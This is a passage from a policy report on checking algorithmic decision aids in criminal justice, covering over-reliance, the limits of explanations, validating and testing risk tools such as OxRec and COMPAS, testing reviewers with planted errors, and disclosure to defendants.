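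A badly designed requirement could encourage over-reliance. Dutch probation officers had to give reasons when they overrode OxRec, which made agreeing with it easier. In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An agency could avoid this by asking officials for a short reason whether or not they agree with the aid.

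### When explanations help

An explanation might help users find errors, but it can also make them more willing to accept the aid's advice, whether or not it is right. Bogert's dissertation on trust in algorithms lists high interpretability, meaning that people can understand how an algorithm works, among the factors that make people more likely to follow its advice.

Vicente and Matute report that explanations reduced over-reliance in some experiments but had no effect or increased it in others. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

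Part of the reason may be that different explanations expose different errors.

| Explanation | Error it could expose | Error it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the facts entered | A conviction that belongs to someone else | The wrong weight for drug use |
| The points added for each fact | A total that doesn't match the published formula | A formula that doesn't suit the local population |
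| A link to the passage behind each claim | A case that doesn't support the claim | A precedent that the tool missed |
| A written argument from a language model | A conflict with facts the user already knows | A false statement that fits the rest of the argument |

The first three give the user something to check against an independent source, such as the case file or the text of a ruling. In Worledge's trial, links to the relevant passages probably helped law students review default judgments faster and more accurately. The written argument is different because the same model produces both the answer and the reasons for it. A reader who can't check the reasons may judge them by how well they are written. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's arguments were about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones.

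An explanation also has to be quick to use. If officials don't have time to read a two-page account of how a model reached a risk score, the account may mainly make the software look well founded.

### Testing the software

Warnings or explanations would not have helped a Dutch probation officer much with the swapped OxRec formulas. Having an agency find such faults centrally is more efficient, because fixing the software once helps every user, including those who never check anything. Such a fix directly raises r in the accuracy formula.

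Validation on local data tests whether a formula works for the people it will score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that New York had found that the COMPAS scale for reoffending predicted well enough, but that Wisconsin had not completed its own study. In California, a 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners and did not recommend using it for individuals. The state's final report in 2010 was more positive about the scale for general reoffending, which reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the scale for violence did not. A court that saw only the 2010 result for general reoffending might wrongly assume that the violence score was as good.

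An agency also needs to check that the software follows the formula, since validation may miss a programming fault. It can run test cases for which someone has worked out the right answers by hand. These should cover every route through the program. For OxRec, one prisoner and one non-prisoner might have been enough to reveal the swap, but the fault in New Jersey's breath test would have required a case with a third sample. The agency should run the tests again after every update, and it helps if someone other than the developer designs them.

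Test cases work less well for a generative assistant, because it can give different answers to the same question and changes whenever the vendor updates the model. A firm could still regularly ask the assistant a set of past research questions that have verified answers. With only 50 questions, though, the firm could miss a problem that affects one answer in a hundred.

### Testing the reviewers

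A court can measure how well human review works by giving reviewers some recommendations with known errors. The court also needs to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

In the EduPanel study, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct output. If court staff did as well and acted on every objection, their review would add slightly less than one percentage point of accuracy to an aid that is right 80% of the time, but would reduce the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time by between four and five points. With the more accurate aid, the court would do better to improve how staff review the output, or to limit their review to the kinds of case where the aid is weakest.

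Such tests need a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers accept 12 of 20, their true acceptance rate could be between about 36% and 81%. If they accept 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. One official would rarely see that many planted errors, but a large agency could combine results from its whole staff. For the Dutch probation service, 100 planted errors would have been about 0.2% of a year's OxRec scores.

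The test should resemble normal work, since people who know they are being tested may check more carefully. Dror and colleagues did this with fingerprint examiners by changing the order of computer matches in their normal casework. A wrong risk score planted in a live case could harm a defendant if nobody removed it in time, so a court could use closed cases or have a supervisor correct the score before the report leaves the office. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. This would help the court, but the test would then overstate how well reviewers do without it.

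A log of overrides takes less work because it uses decisions that officials make anyway. The log should include the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for it, and ideally, what the official thought before seeing the advice. Analysts can then look for patterns, such as officials repeatedly raising the scores of one group. To estimate how many errors officials catch, the agency could have experts thoroughly recheck a random sample of cases, including cases where the official agreed with the aid.

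### Disclosure to the defence

A defendant has more reason than a busy official to look for mistakes in a score. To find them, the defence needs the facts entered, the formula and, if the fault might be in the code, access to the software. Loomis had only the facts, so he could have spotted a wrong number of arrests but not a wrong weight in the formula.

Even full disclosure won't help a defendant who can't afford an expert. OxRec's formula was public, yet nobody noticed the swap for years. A court or public defender's office could make expert checks more practical by paying one expert to examine a tool for all defendants. The proposed American rule on AI evidence would also help the defence, but only with evidence that a party presents.

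Defendants also have no reason to complain about errors in their favour. When OxRec underestimated prisoners' risk, only a prosecutor or the probation service itself would have had a reason to challenge the scores.
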